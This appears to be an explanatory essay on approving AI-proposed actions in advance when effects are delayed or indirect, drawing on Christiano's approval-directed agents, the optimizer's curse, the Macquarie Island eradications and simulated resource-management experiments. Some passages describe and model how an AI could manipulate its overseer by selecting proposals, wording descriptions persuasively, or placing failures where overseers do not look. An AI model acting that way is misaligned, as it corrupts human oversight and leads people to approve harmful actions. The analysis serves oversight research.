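# Human approval of AI-proposed interventions when outcomes are delayed or indirect

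## What approving an action in advance requires

In approval-based oversight, an AI system proposes an action, which goes ahead, or earns reward in training, only if an overseer judges it good. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another AI model. In most versions, the overseer must decide before anyone knows the outcome, and so has to predict what the action will do. This is easy for a simple action such as renaming a file. It gets harder as the feedback delay grows, meaning the time between an action and when anyone can observe its effect. It is also harder when the effect is indirect, meaning that it reaches the thing people care about through at least one intermediate variable.

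Approval can serve as permission that a deployed agent must get before it acts. Such an agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. The timing of its request determines what the overseer can judge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a single command. A request that arrives after an irreversible action is only a notification. Approving single steps can miss harm that builds up over the whole sequence, and Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a record of forty-seven approvals that contains nothing about their combined effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends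 checkpoints based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. To place those checkpoints, someone has to predict which actions are risky.

Human approval can be used to train a system as well as to permit individual actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a system by rewarding the actions it tries; in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings supply the reward. An overseer gives foresight feedback based on a predicted outcome, and hindsight feedback after seeing a real or simulated one. A mistaken permission lets through one bad action, whereas a systematic mistake in the reward teaches the system to propose more actions of the same kind. Permissions also affect training when developers train on records of what users approved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that tired overseers approve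 quickly, and that a system trained on such approvals may drift towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They base this possible feedback loop on research on automation and on flattery by chatbots.

### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, set out the idea of an "approval-directed agent" in a December 2014 post. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh, its human overseer, would give each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later note, *Abstract approval-direction*, states the rule more formally. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), where V(*a*) is how good the human operator would judge *a* to be on reflection. Christiano contrasted this with an agent that maximises some measure of outcomes.

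Christiano argued for approval-directed agents partly because nobody has to write down a goal that stays correct over the whole future, and partly because mistakes should be milder. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, behaves carelessly too, and somebody notices. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem. However, Hugh's judgment limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. If Arthur plays chess, it plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by using AI help to strengthen the overseer in step with the agent. Critics objected early on that a thorough search through possible actions would eventually find one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. Christiano granted that an agent maximising ratings might exploit Hugh's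 errors, and suggested that Hugh's approval should also govern the agent's internal reasoning steps.

Christiano advised Hugh, the human overseer, to rate an action by the consequences he expects from it, so the scheme depends entirely on Hugh's forecasts. These can fail in three ways. Hugh may mispredict the effect. The feedback may come so late, or be so mixed up with other causes, that he never discovers the mistake and predicts no better next time. Or the process that produces the proposals may select them for looking good, in which case Hugh mostly sees proposals that his errors make look better than they are. Better information about the action helps with misprediction but does little about selection, which requires some control over how the AI chooses and describes what it submits.

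### Effects are harder to predict than states

The overseer has to predict a treatment effect, the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. Predicting a state of the world, such as next year's hospital admissions, is usually easier because states persist, so last year's figure is already a decent forecast. The overseer has no similar starting estimate for the difference between two futures, only one of which will happen.

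Suppose that admissions vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to the proposed actions, and that the effects of those actions vary with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who predicts the background variation perfectly but knows nothing about the actions will still forecast admissions with a correlation above 0.99, yet can only guess which actions to approve. Experience doesn't help much either, because an overseer who cannot forecast the background sees only the sum of background and effect. By the usual standards of a clinical trial, that overseer would need about 1,600 cases with the action and as many without it to distinguish an average effect of 1 from zero.

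In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared what happened with and without an intervention. They took 62 runs in which an AI agent had failed at a simulated office task, restored the simulation to its exact state before a chosen step, and let the agent continue after either another model's replacement action or its own original one. When they restarted at a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Judging an intervention only by whether the agent then succeeded would have credited it with all of those recoveries. In one case, the replacement action was a refund, and the agent failed in all five continuations, although it succeeded in three of five without the replacement.

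The experiment also compared foresight with hindsight. Four models diagnosed the failed runs afterwards and also supervised them live, with one chance to replace an irreversible action and no knowledge of how the run would end. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 points in hindsight and by 30.6 live. Its live corrections tended to come early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models showed no detectable difference between hindsight and live supervision, so judging in advance is not necessarily less effective, at least where a run has a few dozen steps and the rules are stable.

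### When practice makes an overseer better

An overseer in a hospital cannot rerun events and has to learn from whatever outcomes come to light. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when this kind of learning produces skilled intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters whose intuition served them well. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

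People can be very good at judging situations that follow regular patterns and show results quickly. Nurses in neonatal intensive care detected life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using some cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Fire commanders usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if they expect it to work. This is very close to approving an action in advance, and commanders have been able to learn it because fires meet both conditions.

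Other professionals meet the conditions for only part of their work. Financial analysts, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but Kahneman and Klein describe feedback on their long-term failures as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they have earned on short-term tasks then carries over to long-term ones. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is no reliable guide to whether a judgement is sound, and that it is safer to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to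 learn it.

An overseer who turns down good proposals may never find out that they were good, because a rejected action usually produces nothing to learn from, whereas an approved one produces an outcome, even if it comes late.

Statistical rules can help where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical prediction did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. They attribute the advantage largely to consistency. But such a rule needs many similar past cases and a measured outcome, and a novel intervention with a long delay may have neither.

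### How many approvals are harmful

A simple model shows how strongly the results of advance approval depend on the overseer's accuracy. Suppose each proposal has a true value, positive if it helps and negative if it harms, and the overseer predicts that value. Both the true values and the predictions are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation *r*, and the overseer approves every proposal with a prediction above zero. Half of all proposals are therefore harmful before review.

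The true value can be written as *r* times the prediction plus √(1 − *r*²) times an independent standard normal error. When prediction is plotted against error, the probability is the same in every direction from the centre, so the probability of falling in a wedge is proportional to its angle. The approved proposals fill a half-plane, which has an angle of π, and the harmful ones among them fill a wedge of angle π/2 − arcsin(*r*). The harmful share of approvals is the ratio of the second angle to the first, which is 1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π.

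| Correlation *r* | Harmful share of all approvals | Average true value of the best-looking of 100 | Chance that the best-looking is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.75 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 1.50 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 2.26 | below 0.1% |

If an overseer's judgments correlate with actual outcomes at *r* = 0.3, about 40% of the proposals they approve are harmful, which is only slightly better than approving by coin flip. Reducing that share to 5% takes a correlation of almost 0.99. At *r* = 0.3, approving only proposals rated at least one standard deviation above average lowers the share to about 32%, but it means rejecting five proposals in six. Adding overseers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses a formula for panels of judges under which twelve people whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1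 independent people.

In the right-hand columns of the table, the AI draws up 100 proposals and submits only the one that will look best to the overseer. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the submitted proposal appears to be worth about 2.5 standard deviations. Its true value averages *r* times that, or 0.75 at *r* = 0.3. Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse, and it appears even when no individual estimate is biased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces James Smith and Robert Winkler's calculations for equally good options, in which picking the best-looking of three leads to an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations, and picking the best-looking of ten leads to 1.54. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment drops to 0.22. *Robustness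 to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) notes that settling for any option that looks better than neutral does not avoid the problem. In the model above, the average proposal approved by that rule at *r* = 0.3 appears to be worth 0.8 standard deviations but is actually worth 0.24.

Choosing the best-looking of 100 proposals helps the overseer, because that proposal is worth three times the average approved one and is harmful about half as often. But if the action also has a downside of 1, an overseer who trusts the predicted value of 2.5 will expect a net gain of 1.5 and approve an action that on average produces a net loss of 0.25.

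Shrinking every prediction towards the average, here by multiplying it by *r*, corrects this kind of error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the error as the easiest kind to beat because this correction exists, but adds that the calculation is often infeasible. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions should come from. That seems the more pressing problem for approvals, because an overseer can learn *r* only by comparing past predictions with outcomes, which are unavailable during a long delay.

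Much of this good behaviour also depends on errors being normally distributed. In general, true value need not rise with apparent value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which, past some point, higher scores on the learned stand-in for reward went with lower true reward. One reason is that a search can reach options for which the predictions were never accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with an accurate, calibrated predictive model and data from randomly assigned treatments, in which the best-looking treatment is predicted to achieve at least half of the best achievable outcome but achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that choosing ever higher scores can drive the true value down without limit, even when errors are small and average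 zero at every true value, if the largest errors are most likely where the true value is worst.

The calculations above assume that the AI only selects among existing proposals and does not affect how the overseer judges them. But an AI that writes the description of its own proposal can change the overseer's prediction of its value. Suppose the wording shifts each prediction by an amount that is unrelated to true value and varies as much as the original predictions. A correlation of 0.3 between predicted and true value then falls to 0.21, and the harmful share of approvals rises from 40% to 43%. The best-looking of 100 proposals now has a predicted value 3.5 standard deviations above average on the original scale, while its true value drops from 0.75 to 0.53 standard deviations above average. If the wording instead raises every prediction by two standard deviations, the overseer approves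 98% of proposals, and 49% of those are harmful.

Persuasion does more harm when it helps the worst proposals most. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect can keep its failures there, and the proposals with the worst flaws would then gain the most from their presentation. If this effect is strong enough, the correlation between how good proposals look and how good they are becomes negative. At *r* = −0.3, 60% of approved proposals are harmful, and the best-looking of 100 proposals has an average true value of −0.75. With a negative correlation, the more widely the AI searches for something the overseer will like, the more harm the approved action does.

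## Removing cats from Macquarie Island

Overseers can misjudge an indirect effect even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In 1983, conservation managers decided to kill every feral cat on Macquarie Island, about halfway between Australia and Antarctica, because the cats were eating its seabirds. The last cat died in 2000. Within about five years after that, rabbits had stripped much of the coastal vegetation, and ecologists still disagree about how much of this damage resulted from removing the cats.

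### Cats, rabbits and a virus

The Australian Antarctic Division, a government research agency, dates the arrival of cats to about 1820 and of rabbits to 1878. Sealers brought the rabbits as food, while rats and mice came ashore by accident. By 1960 botanists feared that grazing rabbits would destroy the island's grasslands. Managers tried poisoned bait and then, in 1966, the myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis. The virus failed to spread, presumably because no insect on the island carried it between rabbits. Managers spent ten years establishing a flea that could carry it, and released the virus again in December 1978.

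Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*, reconstructed the rabbit population from counts at fixed sites, using thermal imaging to correct for animals observers miss. They estimate that there were about 355,000 rabbits in June 1977 and 20,000 to 30,000 within ten years of the virus's release.

The plants recovered, but the cats now had fewer rabbits to eat and turned to seabirds, of which they had already been killing an estimated 60,000 a year in the early 1970s. The shortage of rabbits also reduced the number of cats, which made removing them all look feasible. Serious efforts began in 1985 and a dedicated programme in 1998. ACAP's *How the feral cats of Australia's sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island were successfully eradicated*, a summary from the international agreement on albatrosses and petrels, records 761 cats captured between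 1996 and 2002.

Rabbit numbers rose slowly in the later 1990s and quickly after 2000, peaking at about 222,000 in 2005. Bradshaw (2004) noticed the increase on a return visit and suggested that the loss of the cats might help explain it. By 2006 rabbits had destroyed the tall tussock grass on most of the coastal slopes. A University of Waikato summary puts the affected area at 36% of the island, with moderate to severe damage on 17.5%. The damage also affected birds, which rely on the vegetation for cover. *Rabbits reduce albatross breeding success*, by the campaign group Rabbit Free Australia, reports that the probability of albatrosses breeding dropped by one to two thirds when rabbits were abundant.

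In 2007 the Australian and Tasmanian governments committed A$24.7 million to remove rabbits, rats and mice together. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) describes the project, which Springer managed. Helicopters began dropping poisoned bait in 2010, but bad weather stopped them after they had covered about 8% of the island, and the poison killed scavenging birds. Before trying again in 2011, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, leaving fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. Searchers found 0.93 dead birds per baited hectare in 2010 and 0.11 in 2011. The overseers saw the side effect within weeks, so they could change the method before most of the harm happened.

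Hunters killed the last known rabbit in November 2011, and the parks service declared all three species gone in April 2014. The project cost about A$20 million and finished a year early. Native plants have recovered substantially, and several petrel species have resumed breeding. But a biologist quoted in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* reported that giant petrel numbers fell 30% after the baiting, though Springer later saw signs of recovery in the northern species. Bird, Shaw and Fuller (2024) write in *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back* that the seabirds' recovery has only just begun.

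### What the managers expected

While the cat programme was under way, two scientists from the Tasmanian parks service published their predictions in *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management* (Brothers and Copson, 1988). They expected burrowing petrels and natural plant communities to return if managers removed the cats and kept the rabbits under control. They also considered side effects, such as ship rats following the spreading tussock grass into petrel colonies. They wrote that rabbit control would have to continue indefinitely, and that "greater ecological problems could result" if the work stopped early.

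This forecast depended on a continued supply of the myxoma virus, but the laboratory that made it produced its last batch in October 2000, the year the last cat died. Field staff used the remaining stock over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006.

Researchers disagree about how clearly managers saw the danger. A 1996 plan for removing the cats acknowledged that rabbits might increase, and budgeted for the virus. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues argue in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that this proves managers had recognised the risk. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, found a single sentence about it in the plan. They say the plan's main concern was that controlling rabbits without controlling cats would make the cats turn to the remaining seabirds. In 2009 a parks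 service spokeswoman told the Associated Press that officials had known from the start that rabbits would increase and had judged the risk worth taking (CBS News, *Species Eradication Backfires Big Time*). She was recalling this after the damage, so the 1988 and 1996 documents are better evidence. They suggest that managers expected rabbits to increase, relied on the virus to limit the increase, and had no good estimate of how large it would be without the virus.

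A better forecast might not have changed the decision. Mick Clout, an ecologist at the University of Auckland, told the Associated Press that it would have been ideal to remove the rabbits first or at the same time. But when managers decided to remove the cats, nobody had a method for clearing rabbits and rodents from an island this large, so in practice they could either remove only the cats or leave them. Even when planning for the second eradication began, the largest island cleared of ship rats covered 1,000 hectares, while Macquarie covers 12,785.

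A forecast of the size of the effect could have helped more with the later response. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that managers who expected a large rise in rabbits would have looked for other controls as soon as they learned that virus production was ending, and might have secured money sooner. Planning for the rabbit eradication began in 2004, and full funding came in 2007.

### The dispute over the cause

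In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues blamed the rise in rabbits on the loss of cat predation. They combined rabbit counts, vegetation surveys and satellite images, and stressed that rabbits had increased even though the virus was still in use. They put the cost of further conservation work at more than A$24 million.

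Dowding and colleagues thought a combination of causes was more likely: fewer virus releases, abundant food after twenty years of regrowth, favourable weather, and the loss of the cats. Keith Springer, one of the co-authors, worked for the parks service that had run the cat programme and later led the rabbit eradication. They pointed out that rabbits had established themselves some sixty years after cats arrived, and had been very numerous before 1978 with cats present. They also calculated that 2,000 breeding females could produce almost 40,000 young a year, far more than the 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits that the cats could eat on Bergstrom's figures. At that rate of breeding, then, cats could not have contained the population by themselves, although they might still have slowed its growth.

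Their main objection was statistical. The original models treated the virus as either present or absent, so they could not account for its dwindling supply. With the full set of counts from 1974, the virus and rainfall were the best predictors of rabbit numbers, and cats were significant only in models without the virus.

Bergstrom and colleagues then obtained records of how many rabbits staff had shot with virus-coated pellets each year, and refitted the models for 1991 to 2006. They assumed the virus had almost no effect after 2002, when the last batch expired. The absence of cats was still associated with about 20,000 more rabbits using one set of population estimates and 40,000 more using another. The number of virus releases had a small effect with the first set and no significant effect with the second. Bergstrom and colleagues also suggested that the rabbits succeeded early on because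 cats in the nineteenth century had so many seabirds to eat that they left the rabbits alone.

The reply answers the complaint about the on-off variable, but it cannot fully separate the causes. Cats disappear once in those sixteen years and never return, so the cat variable also includes the effects of anything else that changed permanently around 2000. The fitted coefficients, +0.165 and +0.248 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, multiply rabbit numbers by about 1.5 and 1.8. Terauds and colleagues' later estimates rise at least sevenfold from the low years to the 2005 peak. The two results are compatible because the coefficients reflect an average change, which is smaller than the rise to a peak, but other causes could still explain much of the increase.

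The timing slightly supports Bergstrom's side. Rabbits began increasing before virus supplies became irregular in 1999, and cat trapping had already intensified by then. However, the rabbit counts have gaps, and the smoothing Terauds and colleagues used makes the start of the rise uncertain.

The causes may also have worked together. Dowding and colleagues raise the possibility that the virus reduced rabbit density enough for cats to keep the population low. Rabbits blinded by myxomatosis would also have been easier to catch. If so, the effect of removing cats depended on whether the virus was working, and there is no single correct way to divide the blame between the two. In 2014 Terauds and colleagues still described the cause as a matter of considerable debate, so the overseers never got the clear feedback they needed to correct their model of the island.

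The two sides are closer on whether to remove the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues call the cat eradication much needed. Dowding and colleagues emphasise its benefits to seabirds, noting that grey petrels were breeding on the island again by May 2000, after an absence of more than eighty years, and that several other species were colonising or returning. They also reject the A$24 million as a cost of removing the cats, because managers had planned since 1991 to deal with rabbits and rodents once methods existed, and the bait and transport would have cost about the same with cats present. That seems right about the cost of the rabbit and rodent eradication, but it leaves out the damage done before that eradication took place.

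### Predicting effects through a food web

Ecologists can represent an island like this as a network in which each link has a sign and a strength. Each entry *a*ᵢⱼ of a matrix *A* gives the effect of a small increase in species *j* on the growth rate of species *i*. If people apply a small, steady pressure *u* to one species, such as trapping, the equilibrium populations eventually shift by −*A*⁻¹*u*. The inverse matrix accounts for every route through the network, including feedback loops. The signs multiply along each route, and the contributions of different routes add up.

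Cats harm seabirds directly but help them indirectly by reducing the number of rabbits, which eat the vegetation that shelters seabirds. The net effect of removing cats on seabirds therefore depends on the strength of each of these effects as well as its direction.

As an invented example that ignores feedback, suppose that removing cats directly benefits seabirds by 0.5 and raises rabbits by 0.8, and that each unit of rabbits destroys 0.9 units of vegetation. Vegetation then falls by 0.72. If seabirds lose 0.4 for each unit of vegetation lost, the indirect harm is 0.29 and the net effect is +0.21. If they lose 0.8, the harm is 0.58 and the net effect is −0.08. The net effect becomes negative when seabirds lose more than about 0.69 per unit of vegetation, so an overseer who knows only that this loss is between 0.4 and 0.8 cannot tell whether removing cats helps seabirds.

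| Rise in rabbits | Loss of vegetation | Net effect on seabirds if dependence is 0.4 | Net effect if dependence is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.21 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | +0.43 | +0.36 |

The bottom row adds a virus that holds the rise in rabbits to 0.2. With the virus, removing the cats helps seabirds at either level of dependence, which is roughly what the managers were betting on. The example also leaves out time. Petrels can benefit as soon as the cats are gone, but the harm comes only after rabbits breed and plants disappear, so early monitoring would show something close to the full +0.5.

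In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis showed how common this problem is. He took published food webs, drew plausible interaction strengths at random, and found that the long-run response of one species to sustained pressure on another often changed sign from draw to draw. Later modellers used the same procedure. They fixed the signs of the links, drew many sets of strengths, discarded those that gave an unstable community, and counted how often each species increased. *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* (Buckley, Han and colleagues, 2022) recommends such an approach because data on how species interact are usually scarce.

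Ben Raymond, Dana Bergstrom and others built a model of this kind for Macquarie before the rabbit and rodent eradication was complete. Their abstract, reproduced in ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*, reports that some predictions stayed consistent despite high uncertainty about the links. The model supported the expected benefits and identified a possible side effect, an increase in non-native starlings and redpolls. An overseer can use this kind of result to decide what to monitor. A similar model in the 1990s might have shown that the outlook for seabirds depended on rabbit control, but it could not have predicted that a laboratory would stop making the virus.

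### The record of other eradications

Macquarie is an unusual case. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands, with a success rate of 88%. They defined success as the removal of the target species, so the eradication of Macquarie's cats qualifies. In *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) found that eradications had benefited 236 native animal species and harmed seven. Benefits and harms both go unrecorded where nobody monitors, and a count of animals would miss damage to plants, but the imbalance is large enough to make approval a sensible starting point for a well-planned eradication.

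Recent evidence from Chile fits that pattern. *The Peruvian Diving Petrel Pelecanoides garnotii bounces back* (Méndez, Luna and Luna-Jorquera, 2026) estimates that Choros Island had 89,876 breeding pairs in 2024, 7.5 times as many as in 2013, and attributes the increase to habitat protection and the eradication of rabbits. Outcomes are harder to predict on islands with several invasive species. After cats were removed from Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, managers needed a second campaign against a growing rat population. *Los conejos en las islas Kerguelen llegaron en 1874* (Villellas, 2026) reports that managers in the French Kerguelen Islands now consider it premature to remove rabbits from several islands because the rabbits hold back invasive grasses.

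### How accurate ecological experts are

Few studies score ecologists' forecasts against what later happened. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues did so in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), for 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six participants made estimates, discussed them in groups and revised them. Discussion improved the estimates, and the pooled group judgement was almost always more accurate than the individuals' judgements. However, participants predicted the state of the reef rather than how a treatment would change it.

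*Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks* (Dorrough, Sinclair and Oliver, 2019) reports 29 experts' predictions of the condition of Australian woodland sites after twenty years of conservation management. Sixteen of them also predicted the condition without that management. On average they expected modest benefits, and none at some sites, but their predictions differed widely. The sites were hypothetical, so no outcomes can show which experts were right. The disagreement is still a reason not to rely on any one expert's approval.

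Models do not necessarily predict much better than people. For *Comparing predictions of extinction risk using models and subjective judgement*, McCarthy, Keith and colleagues (2004) generated data from simulated populations and asked researchers to predict the risk of decline, either with a population model or by judgement. The models were only slightly more accurate, though they were roughly unbiased, whereas people overestimated the risk. Because the correct answers came from a simulation, the test leaves out the surprises of a real ecosystem. *A concise guide to developing and using quantitative models in conservation management* (García-Díaz, Prowse and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which models improved on managers' expertise. It also cites the case of Canadian cod, where models overestimated the stock, which led to overfishing.

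## Managing simulated fish stocks and reindeer pastures

Nobody can repeat the events on Macquarie Island to find out what a better decision would have achieved. In a simulation, a researcher can calculate the best possible decisions and compare them with the ones people make. The researcher can also give one person full control, perfect measurements and a single goal, so that politics, rivalry and missing data cannot explain a bad result. The remaining errors are mostly about how the system changes over time.

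Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian specialist in system dynamics (the modelling of systems that change through accumulation and feedback), ran such a test with 83 people, most of them from Norwegian fisheries. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he reports making each participant the sole owner of an identical simulated fish stock. This ruled out the usual explanation of overfishing, that each fisher keeps the whole gain from an extra catch and shares the loss with everyone else. Participants still built 60% too much fishing capacity on average, and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. They overinvested more than they overfished, presumably because they cut their catches once they saw the stock falling. By then they had already paid for the boats. Moxnes compares this combination of too many boats and tough quotas with the recent history of Norway's own fisheries.

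### Why a correct cut can look like a failure

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the fish in a sea or the money in an account. Inflows add to it and outflows reduce it. The stock grows only while the inflow exceeds the outflow, so reducing the outflow does not necessarily make it grow.

Suppose the lichen on a pasture grows by 4 units a year and 600 reindeer eat 6, so the lichen shrinks by 2. If the owner cuts the herd to 500, the reindeer eat 5 and the lichen still shrinks by 1. The cut has halved the rate of loss, but an owner who expected fewer animals to mean more lichen has given up 100 reindeer and watched the pasture get worse, and may well conclude that the cut was a mistake. The lichen starts to recover only when the herd falls below 400, and even then it needs years to rebuild.

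In Moxnes's own reindeer task, growth also depends on how much lichen is left. The participant takes over a pasture from an owner who has increased the herd from 1,150 to 1,850, while the lichen has thinned from 50 mm to 24.4 mm. Every 1,000 animals eat 4 mm a year. The instructions include the full record, so a participant can calculate each year's growth by adding what the herd ate to the change in thickness. Four of the fifteen years look like this:

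| Lichen at start of year (mm) | Herd | Eaten (mm) | Change (mm) | Growth (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 1,150 | 4.6 | −1.8 | 2.8 |
| 39.3 | 1,500 | 6.0 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 31.1 | 1,750 | 7.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| 26.9 | 1,850 | 7.4 | −2.5 | 4.9 |

The lichen grows fastest when it is 30 mm thick, adding 5 mm a year, which is enough to feed 1,250 animals. The record fits the curve *G* = (*L*/3)(1 − *L*/60), where *L* is the thickness and *G* the yearly growth, both in millimetres.

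At the starting thickness of 24.4 mm, the lichen grows by about 4.8 mm, enough for 1,206 animals. Any larger herd thins the lichen, which then grows more slowly, so the loss accelerates. On this curve, a constant herd of 1,800 exhausts the lichen in the seventh year, and a herd of 1,500 in the eleventh. Even 1,250, the right number in the long run, is too many at the start and would reduce the lichen to 22.0 mm in ten years. The quickest way to reach the maximum is to keep no animals in the first year, 1,056 in the second and 1,250 from the third. To approve the first step of that plan, an overseer would have to accept losing a whole year's production, although the previous owner had never kept fewer than 1,150 animals.

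Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* describes an early version of the task, in which 48 people set yearly quotas for the reindeer of West Finnmark, in northern Norway, over twelve years. Overgrazing had already depleted the lichen. All the participants allowed too many animals. On average they earned 29% of the income the best policy would have produced, and half earned less than 10%. The best participant came within 7% of the maximum, so good results were possible.

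Moxnes thinks most participants had a static picture in which the amount of lichen depends directly on the current number of animals. In that picture, a constant herd means constant lichen, and the lichen should not keep declining after the herd is cut. The more successful participants lowered quotas when the lichen declined, with a lag of about a year and a half. This was the right adjustment, but they made it only after the lichen had been damaged.

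### Pending effects and feedback loops

The only delay in the lichen task is the time the stock takes to build up. John Sterman at MIT studied tasks in which actions also take time to have an effect, and each action changes the conditions for the person's next decision. Researchers in this field call this loop "feedback", and it is strong if each action changes those conditions a lot.

Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, put 49 people in charge of the industry that makes a simulated economy's machinery. They included MIT students, economists and several company presidents. The industry needs machinery to make machinery, so ordering more capacity also increases the demand it has to meet. Early in the game, outside orders rise from 450 to 500 units and stay there. The best response restores balance within five periods. A typical participant ordered heavily,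 saw the shortage get worse, ordered more, and ended up with more than three times the original capacity just as demand collapsed. Only four participants regained balance within the game's 36 periods.

Scores measured the average gap between capacity and demand. The mean score was 31 times the optimum, or about 23 times without one extreme result, and the best was four times the optimum. Sterman fitted a decision rule to each person's orders and found that 27 of the 49 took no detectable account of machinery they had already ordered but not received. Participants also treated demand as if their own orders did not affect it. The average rule would have worked well if that had been true, since the simulated economy settled quickly once Sterman cut the link from orders to demand. Sterman calls these errors "misperceptions of feedback", meaning that people misjudge delays and the effects of their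 own decisions on their surroundings.

The same neglect of pending orders appears in the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a supply chain from shop to brewery and orders take at least four weeks to arrive. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 44 players whose costs averaged ten times those of a simple rule with well-chosen settings. On average, players took account of only about a third of the beer already on its way. Most blamed outside demand for the swings in their stocks, although customer demand had changed only once.

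Uncertainty about demand does not fully explain this behaviour. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found growing swings in orders even when every player knew the distribution of demand. Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, kept customer demand constant and told everybody so before the game, but the swings persisted.

An overseer who approves interventions one at a time can make the same mistake. If last month's measure has not yet taken effect, the problem still looks unsolved and a second measure looks justified.

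### Whether delay or feedback strength matters more

A bad score in one complicated game does not show which feature caused it, so Paich and Sterman (1992) varied the strength of the feedback in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*. In their game, 122 MIT students set the price and production capacity of a new product for ten simulated years. Word of mouth made sales take off, and sales dropped once most potential customers owned the product. A naive rule that projected recent growth forward and added a fixed margin to costs made more profit than the student in 492 of 565 games.

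Students did worst, even relative to this rule, when word of mouth was strong and customers seldom bought replacements. They lost $121 million on average, while the rule earned $229 million. With weak word of mouth and frequent replacement, they earned $605 million against the rule's $922 million. Many students also made the boom and bust worse by matching a competitor's price cuts when they already could not fill their orders, which attracted more customers and saturated the market sooner.

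Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied delay and feedback strength separately. Participants adjusted production to keep an inventory near zero, and in most games their production also raised or lowered sales, either immediately or after two or four periods. Diehl scored them by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score is 1. They averaged 0.70 when production did not affect sales and about 0.48 when the effect was strongest in either direction. Delay length made almost no difference, with averages of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for delays of zero, two and four periods. Only nine people completed the study, so it could have missed a moderate effect of delay. Participants did fairly well in many games, keeping costs within 50% of the minimum in 41% of them.

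Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, got the opposite result in another inventory game, with 24 engineering students. Delays worsened performance, especially long ones after which the effect arrived nearly all at once. Feedback strength made no significant difference. They cite Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) among earlier experiments in which feedback strength did matter.

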